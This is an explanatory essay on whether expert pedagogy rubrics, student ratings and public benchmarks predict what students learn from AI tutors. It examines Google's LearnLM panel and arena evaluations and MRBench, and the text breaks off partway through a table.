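# Expert pedagogy rubrics and tutoring benchmarks: do they predict what students learn from AI tutors?

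## Student ratings, expert rubrics and learning tests as three measures of a tutor

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one learner at a time through conversation. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A developer can change the tutor's behavior in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions or replacing the model. To find out whether the new version teaches better than the old one, developers can ask students or teaching experts, or test what students have learned.

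A student rating is a learner's judgement of how helpful or pleasant the tutor was, given as a thumbs-up, a number of stars or a survey answer. A popular product collects ratings continuously at almost no cost.

For a rubric score, an expert rater (a teacher, tutor or education researcher) reads the transcript and scores the tutor on written criteria for good teaching, such as whether the tutor withholds the answer or adapts to the learner. This takes hours of paid expert time. A language model used as an "AI judge" can apply the rubric in minutes.

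A learning outcome is what the student can do without help after the tutoring, on a test, a later problem or a whole course. If the student also took a comparable test beforehand, the later score minus the earlier one is the learning gain. Measuring it requires real students who still have something to learn, a comparison group, and enough people in each group to distinguish an effect from chance. The researchers behind *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), for example, took two months to measure the gains of 2,383 students. A team that changes its model every week can't wait two months for each result, so rubrics are attractive. How well a test measures learning also depends on its timing and content. A quiz five minutes after the session, for example, is weak evidence of what the student will remember in a month.

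### One fraction problem, two replies

Suppose a ten-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 because she added the numerators and the denominators. She asks an AI tutor what went wrong. The tutor explains that the fractions need a common denominator, rewrites them as 3/6 and 2/6, and gives the answer, 5/6. She copies it down, clicks the thumbs-up and moves on.

Another tutor asks her which is larger, her 2/5 or the 1/2 she started with. She grumbles, but eventually sees that her total is smaller than one of its parts. The tutor then asks what size of piece would let her count both fractions together. The exchange takes six minutes, and she rates it two stars out of five. An expert rater would probably score this tutor well above the other one, because it withheld the answer, addressed her mistake and left the thinking to her.

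The next day, the student has to add 3/4 and 1/5 on a worksheet without a tutor. She may get 19/20 because the guided questions helped her work out why the pieces must be the same size. Or the questions may have taught her only that 2/5 was wrong, while the plain worked solution would have given her a procedure to repeat. Neither the star ratings nor the rubric scores show which happened. Her worksheet alone can't show which tutor would have taught her more, because nobody knows what she would have written after the other reply. Comparing the tutors requires randomly assigning many students to them.

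### Why a satisfied student may have learned less

The best-known evidence that satisfaction can mislead comes from physics classes without AI. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In week 12 of each course, the researchers randomly split the students between two rooms for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, students in one room worked on sample problems in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions, and they saw the full solution after each attempt. Students in the other room heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the same problems while they filled in the same handouts. The rooms swapped methods for the second class, on fluids, so every student experienced both.

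After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The author who wrote the tests worked from a list of learning objectives and had no access to the slides, and the instructors did not see the tests. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations (SD) higher after the active classes than after the lectures, but their ratings of how much they had learned were 0.56 SD lower. An effect in SD is the difference between groups divided by the spread of scores, so an effect of 0.46 would move an average student in the lecture to roughly the 68th percentile of that group.

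Deslauriers and colleagues give three reasons why students' sense of how much they had learned did not match their test scores. First, a smooth explanation feels like understanding. Second, novices are poor judges of their own knowledge. Third, students new to active classes took the effort as a sign that they were failing to learn. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Of 17 students interviewed afterwards, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 spoke of frustration or confusion. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning somewhat more accurately. The test came straight after the class, so the experiment did not measure retention.

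A chatbot's instant, well-organised answer is much like that lecture. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), the report on Google's LearnLM tutor, argues that developers train general assistants to be "helpful", and that this kind of help can deprive students of practice while leaving them with an illusion of mastery.

But student ratings sometimes agree with test results. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used a very similar design with 146 second-year medical students. Test scores were again higher after the active session, by 0.27 SD, but this time the students' feeling of learning was higher too, by 0.56 SD. These students had been in team-based classes the year before, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before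 the instructor explained it. Either difference might explain why the feeling of learning reversed, but the trial tested neither. Survey data in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* are closer to the Harvard pattern. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. A developer who has only ratings can't know whether they agree with what a learning test would show.

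### The ideas behind the rubrics

Rubrics are meant to get closer to learning by scoring behaviour that research on learning recommends. Scaffolding means giving a learner just enough support to manage a task they couldn't do alone, and withdrawing it as they improve. Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it, which makes it easier to recall later. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, which holds only a few items at once. A long block of text or an aimless search for a method can use it all up, which is the usual reason for showing beginners worked examples. Metacognition is a learner's grasp of what they do and don't understand. These ideas can conflict when a student is stuck, because trying again gives her retrieval practice but may overload her working memory, which is a reason to show her the solution. Koedinger and Aleven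 (2007) called this the assistance dilemma. Too much help removes the practice, too little leaves the student floundering, and the right amount depends on the student and the task. A criterion that simply penalises giving the answer applies the same rule in every case. The educators whom Jurenka and colleagues consulted were more careful and asked that tutors not give solutions away "prematurely", so the rater has to judge the timing.

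### What a quick measure has to do

Rubric scores used in place of a learning test are a surrogate measure, a term from medicine for a quick or cheap measurement that replaces the outcome people care about. Doctors track tumour size or blood pressure, for example, because survival takes years to observe. A surrogate must meet four conditions to be useful for choosing between tutors.

A measure of a tutor must be reliable. Two raters who read the same transcript should give about the same score. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than noise, and it runs from 0 to 1.

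A measure must distinguish between tutors. If five tutors all score between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, the scores don't help a developer choose between them, even if the raters agree perfectly.

It must predict the outcome, so that a tutor with a higher score also produces larger learning gains.

A measure must also keep predicting learning once developers optimise for it. Good tutors may well ask more questions than bad ones when nobody is optimising for the number of questions, but a model trained to ask questions may end every message with one, whether or not it is useful. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) argue that developers can improve the usual proxies for learning in education without improving students' growth. This condition also takes the most work to check, because each round of optimisation requires a new learning test.

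### Why a correlation is not enough

The natural evidence that rubrics predict learning is a correlation between rubric scores and learning gains, but relying on such a correlation can mislead, as it did with heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with an almost fourfold risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and the US regulator approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 people a year came to take them before anyone had checked whether they prevented deaths. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a randomised trial later found 63 deaths among patients taking two of the drugs, compared with 26 in the matching placebo group.

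Fleming and DeMets argued in 1996 that a measure can stand in for an outcome only if a treatment's effect on the measure predicts its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement than correlation. They describe four ways this can fail, all with plausible counterparts in tutoring. A rubric may measure something that accompanies good teaching without causing learning, such as a warm tone. A new tutor may improve everything in the rubric but not something else that matters, such as the number of problems the student solves. It may teach better in a way the rubric doesn't score, such as by writing more accurate practice problems. Or it may do unintended harm, for example if long guided exchanges tire students until they quit. Fleming and DeMets considered this last kind of failure the most important.

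A rubric can correlate perfectly with learning within each of two tutors and still rank the tutors wrongly. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows this with two straight lines. In an invented example with two tutors, each rubric point goes with exactly 2 points of learning gain for tutor A and exactly 3 for tutor B, so the correlation within each tutor is 1. Tutor A averages 4 on the rubric and tutor B averages 3, so students gain an average of 8 points with A and 9 with B. A developer who picked the tutor with the higher rubric score would pick the one whose students learn less. The rubric would give the right answer if both tutors lay on the same line, or if the developer already knew the two slopes from earlier learning tests.

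### Prediction across sessions and prediction across tutors

The two-tutor example depends on the difference between session-level and tutor-level prediction. Scores predict gains at the session level if, among conversations with one tutor, the higher-scoring ones come with larger gains. They predict gains at the tutor level if tutors with higher average scores produce larger average gains. A developer choosing between two versions of a tutor needs to know whether scores predict gains at the tutor level.

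Sessions with higher rubric scores can show larger learning gains even if the tutor's teaching didn't cause the difference. A motivated student writes full replies, which give the tutor more to respond to and so raise its rubric score. The same student would probably have learned more than others with any tutor.

Cancer researchers make this distinction between individual patients and whole trials, and a surrogate can predict well at one level and badly at the other. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses the use of tumour disappearance by the time of surgery as a surrogate in breast cancer patients who receive drugs before the operation. Patients whose tumour had disappeared faced less than half the risk of relapse, other failure or death that other patients did (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on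 tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on that later outcome. A different surrogate, time without recurrence in patients taking drugs against one type of breast cancer, predicted well at both levels, and treatments' effects on it explained 85% of the variation in their effects on survival.

A measure can also become less predictive over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in survival effects across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to new treatments that patients could receive after their disease had progressed. A rubric checked against last year's tutors could similarly become less predictive of learning when the models change.

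Tutor-level evidence is scarce because each tutor supplies only one data point, however many sessions it has held. With 12 tutors, an observed correlation of 0.5 between rubric scores and learning has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.8, so the rubric could be useless or excellent at predicting learning.

Session-level data can still be useful. Technology companies face a similar problem when they choose a quick metric to stand in for long-term customer value. Their standard cautionary example is clickbait, because people who click more also buy more, but a misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examined 262 past experiments and 69 candidate metrics. Metrics more strongly linked to the long-term measure among customers also tended to agree with it better across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. If the same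 pattern holds in tutoring, session-level correlations could help a team decide which of several rubrics to try first, but they would not show that the chosen rubric ranks tutors correctly.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

A weak correlation between rubric scores and learning gains has an innocent explanation too, because noise in either measure pulls the observed figure towards zero. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) give the standard formula, known as the attenuation formula:

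$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{rubric}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{gain}}}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the rubric score has a reliability of 0.7 and the learning gain has a reliability of 0.4. Gains are often less reliable than single test scores because they carry the errors of two tests. The expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.32. Even if the rubric tracked learning perfectly, the expected correlation would be only about 0.53.

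Dividing the observed correlation by the same square root gives an estimate of the true correlation. Osborne (2003), in *Effect Sizes and the Disattenuation of Correlation and Regression Coefficients*, gives the example of an observed 0.40 that becomes 0.50 when both measures have a reliability of 0.80. He also warns that if a researcher underestimates the reliabilities, the corrected figure comes out too high and can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. He advises reporting both the observed and corrected figures, and looking for better measures or other methods when reliability falls below 0.70.

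Correcting a correlation between tutor averages requires the reliabilities of those averages. An average over several hundred sessions is usually far more reliable than a score for one session, so using session-level reliabilities would overcorrect the correlation. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If one tutor happens to draw stronger students, its rubric scores and learning gains may both rise, and the observed correlation is then too high instead of too low. Provenzano avoids this problem by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment and taking the quick metric from one half and the slow metric from the other. A tutoring study with enough sessions could likewise split each tutor's students at random, taking rubric scores from one half and learning gains from the other.

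## Expert panels: how Google scored its LearnLM tutors

LearnLM is Google's name for language models that it trains further on examples of teaching. Three reports published between May 2024 and May 2025 describe in detail how Google had expert raters score these models as tutors. The raters favoured Google's tutor each time. None of the evaluations tested what students had learned, so the worth of the scores depends on where the criteria came from, who played the student and what the raters compared.

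### Where the five principles came from

Jurenka and colleagues, whose report came first, started with two workshops in the UK, one for 60 learners, mostly university students, and one for 34 educators, mostly high-school teachers of science, technology or mathematics. Participants met in groups of five to eight to talk about their own experience of education, then imagined a learner in difficulty and discussed how AI might help or make things worse. Many of the learners already used chatbots and were happy to work around the mistakes. The educators were more sceptical and worried about invented facts, cheating, and "wall-of-text" answers that ignored the learner's level.

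The team also followed three adults through the first weeks of an online Python course. Researchers posed as the AI tutor in a chat window, a "Wizard of Oz" method that lets designers try out a product before it exists. The learners wanted short messages, small steps and frequent checks of what they knew, and didn't want the tutor to give too much away. The team separately interviewed six teachers and academics who work on AI and learning science.

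The team chose five principles based on these conversations and a review of research. A good tutor should encourage active learning, where the learner does something with the information instead of just reading it. It should also manage cognitive load by breaking material into pieces, deepen metacognition, stimulate curiosity, and adapt to the learner's goals and needs. Teachers then helped turn each principle into behaviour that a rater could look for in a transcript. One item for active learning is "The tutor makes the student think by asking questions where appropriate".

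This is a sensible way to find out what teachers and students value, but it can't show how much each principle contributes to learning, or what a tutor should do when two of them conflict. For example, early versions of the tutor scored well for not giving away answers too quickly, but users complained that it asked needless questions, which slowed them down and frustrated them. The team steered later versions away from this behaviour. Their scores for guiding students to the answer fell, while their scores for asking questions appropriately rose. Jurenka and colleagues describe the two criteria as naturally opposed. The change may well have been right, but the team based it on user feedback, and a learning test could have shown whether the slower tutor taught more.

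### Seven benchmarks for one tutor

LearnLM-Tutor, the system in the 2024 report, was Gemini 1.0 with additional training on teaching conversations. The team compared it with the same Gemini 1.0 given written instructions to behave like a tutor. They first had to decide who would talk to the tutors and who would score the results.

Jurenka and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of the trade-offs in evaluating a tutor and chose seven benchmarks to cover it. Real students produce the most realistic conversations, but they are hard to recruit and a researcher can't control how they use the tutor. People paid to play students are always available, though they may not behave like students. A role-player who knows the subject will catch errors, but has nothing to learn and may never ask a beginner's naive questions. Teachers judge teaching better than learners do, but are harder to find. Scoring a single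 reply is easier than scoring a whole conversation, though the whole conversation may reveal more about the teaching. In the table, a "clear" difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

| Benchmark | Who talked to the tutor | Who or what scored it | LearnLM-Tutor against prompted Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner feedback | Learners in a free 45-minute session | The same learners, on seven questions | Higher on most questions; clear only for confidence in applying the material alone |
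| Turn-level teaching | The same learners | Expert raters, usually three or more per reply | Clearly better at promoting engagement, one of nine teaching moves |
| Conversation-level teaching | Subject experts playing learners | Expert raters | Higher on every item but one; clear for asking questions and for giving the student openings |
| Side-by-side comparison | Subject experts playing learners | Expert raters | Clearly preferred on four of five questions; no difference on accuracy |
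| AI critics | Nobody; the team prepared the prompts | A language model | Higher on active engagement, misconceptions, guidance and staying on topic |
| Probability of human teaching | Human learners with human tutors | A calculation of how probable each model finds the human tutor's messages | Clearly higher |
| Student interviews | Students on a university programming course | Ten of the students | No comparison with Gemini 1.0 |

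In turn-level scoring, raters judge one reply at a time. They first decide whether a move, such as pointing out a mistake, would be appropriate at that moment, and then whether the tutor made it. In one example from the report, a learner says that it is hard not to ramble when nervous. The tutor suggests recording the speech and listening for where it wanders, but doesn't ask a question. The raters accepted this reply as an explanation but marked it down for engagement.

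This two-step judgement is better than a rule that rewards questions everywhere, because it lets a teacher judge when a question is appropriate. The teacher still has to guess what the learner needs from a few typed lines. Scoring a whole conversation gives her more evidence but is harder, because she has to remember the entire exchange while she answers a long questionnaire.

Most of the 2024 differences between LearnLM-Tutor and Gemini 1.0 were too small or too uncertain to establish. In the item-by-item ratings, the clear differences all concerned engagement. LearnLM-Tutor asked more useful questions and gave students more chances to reply. Raters tended to score it lower for speaking encouragingly and for recognising what the student had got right, though neither difference was clear. The team had trained the tutor to resist flattery and to write shorter messages (about 298 tokens, or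 word fragments, compared with 423), and suspected that either change could have made it seem colder.

LearnLM-Tutor's training data and the rubric were based on the same ideas. Teachers wrote example conversations for the training that showed all the behaviours the team wanted. Other teachers later found more of those behaviours in the transcripts, which was good evidence that the training had worked but much weaker evidence that the behaviours help students, because nobody had tested them separately. Hardy and Kim count the preference measures in the 2024 report among the proxies they warn about.

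Across versions of the tutor, the team found a "surprisingly strong" correlation between the AI critics' average scores and the human raters' scores. But there were only a handful of versions, and the later ones were generally better, so any two measures that rose over time would correlate. In a separate test of quiz sessions, generalist raters preferred LearnLM-Tutor to Gemini 1.0 by 2.13 to 1, and teaching experts by 2.11 to 1. For that task, at least, the experts' overall preference added little to the generalists'.

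The interviews came closest to real study. Arizona State University offered LearnLM-Tutor to students on an introductory programming course, and 74 of the 113 who signed up used it. Nine of the ten students interviewed preferred it to the other help on the course, mostly because it answered immediately. Half felt that they had to check its facts or couldn't trust it. Three did not feel confident that they could keep learning to code without it. Those last answers relate to learning outcomes more directly than most of the ratings do, but they come from only three students, and the study had no comparison group.

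### The learning scientists' objection

In November 2025, Jeremy Roschelle, Elizabeth McLaughlin and Ken Koedinger criticised the 2024 report in *Beyond Benchmarks*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. All three work on the science of learning, and Koedinger is one of the two researchers who named the assistance dilemma. Google revised its report in a version dated 28 November and noted that it had changed parts of the text in response to their feedback.

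The original version had a section called "Lack of universal best pedagogical practices". It quoted a remark that education research had only begun "entering the 20th century" at the dawn of the 21st, and said the field's theories often rested on inconclusive evidence. As evidence of the field's disorder, it cited a review led by Koedinger himself, which had drawn thirty teaching principles from only nine sources. It argued that these principles can be combined in too many ways for anyone to explore by hand. Training on examples, it suggested, might capture good teaching that no one could write down as rules.

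In the revised version, the section is called "Lessons from learning science" and urges developers to work with learning scientists. The revision keeps the seven benchmarks and the results. Its abstract still attributes the slow progress of AI tutors partly to "the challenges in defining excellent pedagogy".

How much researchers know about good teaching affects how a company should evaluate its tutor. If they don't know what good teaching is, a panel of experienced teachers is about as good a judge as the company can find, and the company can reasonably write its own rubric. But if researchers know a fair amount, including which students a technique helps and when, a rubric that omits those conditions leaves out useful knowledge. Developers should then also use the field's methods, including testing students afterwards. The original report makes a strong point about the number of possible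 combinations, but that point supports learning tests at least as much as panels, because expert intuition is likely to go wrong when so many options are untested.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, had complained soon after the report appeared that it reflected a "dated and psychology-heavy" understanding of learning science and seemed limited to work on older tutoring software. A panel that drew more on the same learning science might not have satisfied him, even if it satisfied Koedinger.

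### Why the team stopped defining good teaching

By the time of this dispute, Google had changed its approach to training. Schools, companies and government agencies had responded to the first report, and the team held more than 20 follow-up interviews. In *LearnLM*, Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues (2024) concluded that the ideal behaviour of an AI tutor is "prohibitively difficult to define". What suits one age group, subject or culture may be wrong for another. Developers mainly wanted a model that would follow instructions, for example by withholding the answer even when a student tried to trick it. They also couldn't afford to retrain a special tutor every time a better general model came out.

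The team therefore trained its next model to follow teaching instructions, an approach Modi and colleagues call "pedagogical instruction following". A system instruction is text that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts, and it takes precedence over anything the student types. In the new training data, every conversation opened with a different system instruction that described the teaching in that conversation. Raters also judged candidate replies by how closely they followed the instruction. The team trained a second model to predict those judgements and used its predictions as the reward in further training. This further training improved the tutor considerably more than copying examples did. Because each teaching example had its own instruction, the team could mix the examples into Gemini's general training without making Gemini teach in every conversation.

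This approach leaves much of the responsibility for good teaching to whoever writes the instruction. If a developer writes "never give the answer", a tutor working as intended will withhold a worked example from a beginner who badly needs one. Google no longer trained a single definition of good teaching into the model, but it still used one in the evaluation, where raters scored the conversations on a rubric with the same five principles.

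### Role-played lessons and a second panel

The evaluation began with 49 written scenarios. Each gave a subject and topic, a setting (a class or independent study), a learning goal, any material the student was working from, and a persona describing how the student tends to act. Each scenario also fixed the student's opening message and the tutor's system instruction. The team drew the scenarios from uses that education companies, schools and Google's product groups had described.

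Experts with advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring experience then played the students. (The report gives their number as 186 in one place and 168 in another.) Each took a short training session, passed a quiz and chose a scenario, then acted it out with two AI systems in turn, one of which was always LearnLM. The order was random, and the screen did not name the models. Both systems received the same system instruction, material and opening message. After that the conversations could diverge, but each had to run to at least ten messages.

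A separate group of experts with the same qualifications (248 or 228; the paper again gives both figures) read the transcripts. Each rater studied the scenario, read one conversation and answered 29 questions about the teaching on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". After doing the same for the other conversation, the rater compared the two on another seven-point scale, answering questions such as "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" The team aimed for three independent raters per pair. The study produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments. The statistical analysis accounted for each person making several judgements, which would otherwise have made the results look more certain than they were.

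Without fixed scenarios, one tutor might get an eager student with an easy question and another a bored student with a hard one. Raters judged that the role-players had followed the scenario in 93.2% of the transcripts.

An expert who plays a student also decides when that student understands. Suppose a tutor gives a hint about a quadratic equation to an expert playing a confused fifteen-year-old. The expert already knows how to solve the equation, so she has to decide whether the student would now see the point. If she thinks the hint is good, she has the student see it. The rater then reads a transcript in which the student understands after a good hint. The expert's beliefs about teaching have shaped both the score and the apparent evidence for it.

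Because of the ten-message minimum, this method also can't detect a tutor that drives students away. A real student who finds guided questions tiresome can close the window or ask a different chatbot, but a paid role-player has to carry on.

### What a 31% preference means

Raters preferred LearnLM to OpenAI's GPT-4o with an average strength of 31%, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 11%, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model Google built LearnLM from, with 13%. These percentages measure how strongly raters preferred LearnLM, not how often they preferred it or how much more students would learn.

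The percentages are most naturally read as positions on the seven-point comparison scale. If the points are numbered from −3 (strong preference for the other tutor) through 0 (no preference) to +3 (strong preference for LearnLM), then 31% of the way from the middle to the top is 0.31 × 3, or about 0.9. On this reading, the average judgement favoured LearnLM over GPT-4o by about one step, over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a third of a step, and over Gemini 1.5 Pro by about 0.4 of a step.

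The same average could result if nearly every rater slightly preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, or if about 65 in 100 strongly preferred LearnLM and the other 35 preferred GPT-4o just as strongly. The difference matters to a school, because in the second case GPT-4o may be the better choice for a large group of lessons or students.

The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative of the three because LearnLM shares its base, so the 13% reflects what the teaching data added. GPT-4o and Claude differ from LearnLM in many other ways. LearnLM also had the highest average in all five rubric categories and on almost all of the 29 questions, with its largest leads in active learning, metacognition and curiosity.

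The experts who had played the students were less impressed than the raters. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had similar qualifications to the raters and had taken part in the conversations that the raters read. In a sample of 203 of their written explanations, those who chose LearnLM more often mentioned that it kept to the topic, challenged them or handled answers well. Those who chose another model tended to mention clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation. In an example of the assistance dilemma, one expert complained that LearnLM was too reluctant to give answers "when it was clear the student needed it".

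In its blog post *LearnLM outperformed other AI models in a recent technical study*, Google specified that LearnLM had done better at "adhering to the principles of learning science". This fairly summarizes what the raters assessed, although the headline left out the qualification.

### The 2025 arena

Google next built this teaching ability into the main Gemini models and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with four competitors. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) again used role-play, two separate panels and 49 scenarios. The study ran from 7 to 17 May 2025. In the first stage, 189 educators and teaching experts held 2,666 blind conversations, which made 1,333 match-ups. In the second, 206 experts used a 25-item rubric to make 4,306 assessments, an average of 3.2 per match-up.

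Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five principles, with scores ranging from 82.0% for adapting to the student to 84.4% for active learning. A score of 82% corresponds to about +2 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the raters broadly agreed that the tutor had done what the rubric asked. The December 2024 percentages measure something different.

The headline results are win rates on the question of which tutor had shown better tutoring, leaving out ties. The arena converts them into Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual scale, the expected share of wins for tutor A over tutor B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

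$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Solving for the gap gives the last column of this table.

| Opponent | Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the better tutor | Rating gap implied |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | about 78 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | about 158 points |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% | about 183 points |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | about 261 points |

ChatGPT-4o was the version then running in the ChatGPT app, and GPT-4o was an older release from August 2024. The large gap between two models with almost the same name is a good reason to be careful about any claim that "GPT-4o" is a good or bad tutor.

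Gemini also appears to have taken part in every match-up, since an average of 6.8 role-players tried each pairing in each scenario, and 49 scenarios × 4 opponents × 6.8 gives the full 1,333. ChatGPT-4o ranks above Claude because it did better against Gemini, and no rater seems to have compared ChatGPT-4o and Claude directly. An indirect ranking would be reliable if tutoring quality were a single quantity, but a direct contest could turn out differently if ChatGPT-4o is strong in the same lessons as Gemini and Claude is strong in different ones.

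How far the raters agreed is harder to say. The body of the report gives the number of raters per match-up but no measure of their agreement. Averaging does help, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If one rater's score has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

$$\frac{k \times r}{1 + (k - 1) \times r}$$

If a single rater's reliability were 0.3 (an invented figure), the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.56, which is still poor for judging one conversation. Random disagreement matters much less when comparing two tutors over about 330 match-ups, and an 82% win rate is very unlikely to be noise. But averaging can't remove a bias that the raters share, so if most experienced tutors overvalue guided questioning, adding more of them won't correct the scores.

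The blind design kept brand loyalty from affecting the result, but the competitors were still not on an equal footing in every respect. Google had assembled the scenarios, written the rubric with outside specialists, and trained its own model on the same broad idea of teaching. Its leads were often smaller on some narrower tests in the report that had right answers. Gemini and ChatGPT-4o tied at 84.1% when grading 2,000 answers by Ghanaian students. On a test of spotting mathematics mistakes, Gemini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 87.4% to 85.8% overall, but Claude was very slightly ahead on the answers that were actually wrong. Google had replaced that test's original AI judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini was classifying its own replies.

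### When the student and the rater disagree

Role-players and raters disagreed again in the arena. The role-players rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally when asked in which conversation they had been better able to reach their learning goal. The second panel read the same conversations and ranked Gemini clearly first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good at all as a tutor.

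Google's team explains this as a conflict between what feels helpful at the time and what is sound teaching, and cites the Harvard experiment that compared active classes with lectures. The comparison is reasonable, but the Harvard researchers had test scores showing that their students misjudged how much they had learned. The arena produced only two sets of opinions, both from experienced educators. The raters may have recognized that an easy answer would have taught nothing, or the role-players may have noticed that the student needed a direct explanation at that point. We can't tell from one person's remark about laziness which happened more often.

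*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* also gives a reason to doubt that criteria from human teaching apply to AI tutors. Socratic questioning, in which the teacher makes the student do most of the reasoning, works partly because the student trusts and respects the teacher. The team suggests that people treat chatbots more transactionally and may be less willing to struggle. If so, a question that scores well on the rubric and works for a teacher could drive a student away from a chatbot. This is a serious problem for the method because the role-players had agreed to sit through the lesson and the raters knew good questioning mostly from human classrooms.

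### From panels to trials

In 2024, Jurenka and colleagues at Google called improvement in real students' learning outcomes an important test of any AI tutor, and observed that very few studies had tested this. Modi and colleagues, also at Google, distinguished "intrinsic" evaluation, which scores a model against a standard of good teaching, from "extrinsic" evaluation, which measures its effects. They argued that intrinsic evaluation is faster and shows developers what to fix, but that it is "unclear how well the results translate to improvements in learning outcomes". Five months later, Google's arena report described this as a "crucial question" and called for randomised trials.

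The arena report also described early results on AI and learning as promising, citing among other works a meta-analysis of ChatGPT's effects on students by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan. The journal has since retracted the meta-analysis, as 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* reports. The evidence for optimism in May 2025 was therefore weaker than it appeared, although the report also cited individual experiments that don't depend on the retracted paper.

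Google still included the panels in its account of its products in November 2025, when its statement *Evidence-Based Exemplar* said that the company measures its model against the five principles. Modi and colleagues had hoped for wider agreement on how to assess AI tutors, but in August 2026 Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* praised Google's internal rubric and found that the industry still had no universally accepted benchmark.

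In September 2026, the newest expert comparison on Google's LearnLM page still covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had released newer models. An outside study, *The learner who does not learn* (2026), examined Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because the Gemini family includes LearnLM. It scored the model's responses to 2,000 scenarios on a different teaching metric, then had experts evaluate the 30 lowest-scoring and 8 highest-scoring cases. That is a good way to look for failures, but it can't show whether Google's panel would have rated the newer Gemini above the older one.

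The newer evidence on Google's page comes from randomised trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and Eedi, describes a trial of LearnLM with Eedi, a mathematics platform. Another trial tested Gemini's Guided Learning mode in Sierra Leone. The trials and the panels did not cover the same set of competing tutors, so a developer can't compare Google's rubric scores with its learning results to see whether the tutor that experts ranked higher also taught more.

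## Annotated tutoring dialogues and public benchmarks

Google needed hundreds of experts for each of its comparisons, and would have to hire more to judge a new model. A pedagogy benchmark is cheaper to reuse because its makers collect tutoring situations once and publish them with a scoring method that anyone can use to test a new model.

A typical benchmark item is an unfinished conversation in which a student has just made a mistake. The model under test writes the tutor's next message, and a person or a program scores it. No student answers the message, because the real conversation ended long ago or there was no real student.

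### Where the conversations come from

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) describes two collections that supply many of the mathematics items. One of them, Bridge, contains 700 snippets of real online tutoring by novice tutors. To rewrite each novice's reply, expert teachers first identified the type of error, then chose a strategy and an intention, such as getting the student to elaborate on the faulty step. Each snippet therefore has two human replies, but the student saw only the novice's, so nobody knows whether the expert's would have helped more.

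MathDial has about 2,900 conversations in which human teachers tutored a language model playing a student. The problems come from GSM8k, a public set of school word problems with numerical answers. The simulated student starts from a wrong solution, so a benchmark maker knows both the mistake and the correct answer. The conversations are longer than those in Bridge. But the teachers were responding to a simulation of a confused child, so the dataset can't show whether their tutoring helped children learn.

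### MRBench and its eight dimensions

Earlier researchers had each scored tutors on different criteria, which made their results hard to compare. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) built a shared benchmark, MRBench, from 60 Bridge conversations and 132 MathDial conversations that ended in a student's mistake or confusion. Seven language models wrote the next tutor message for each conversation. Annotators then labeled these messages and the human replies, 1,596 in total, on eight dimensions.

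Suppose a student has to work out how many pencils are left when someone buys three boxes of 24 and gives away 10. She writes 24 + 3 = 27, then 27 − 10 = 17. One tutor replies with a hint: "Look again at your first step. If one box holds 24 pencils, how many are in two boxes?" Another explains: "Good try! You were right to take away 10, but three boxes means 3 × 24, not 24 + 3. That makes 72, and 72 − 10 leaves 62." An annotator might label the two invented replies like this:

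| Dimension | What the annotator decides | Desired label | Hint | Explanation |
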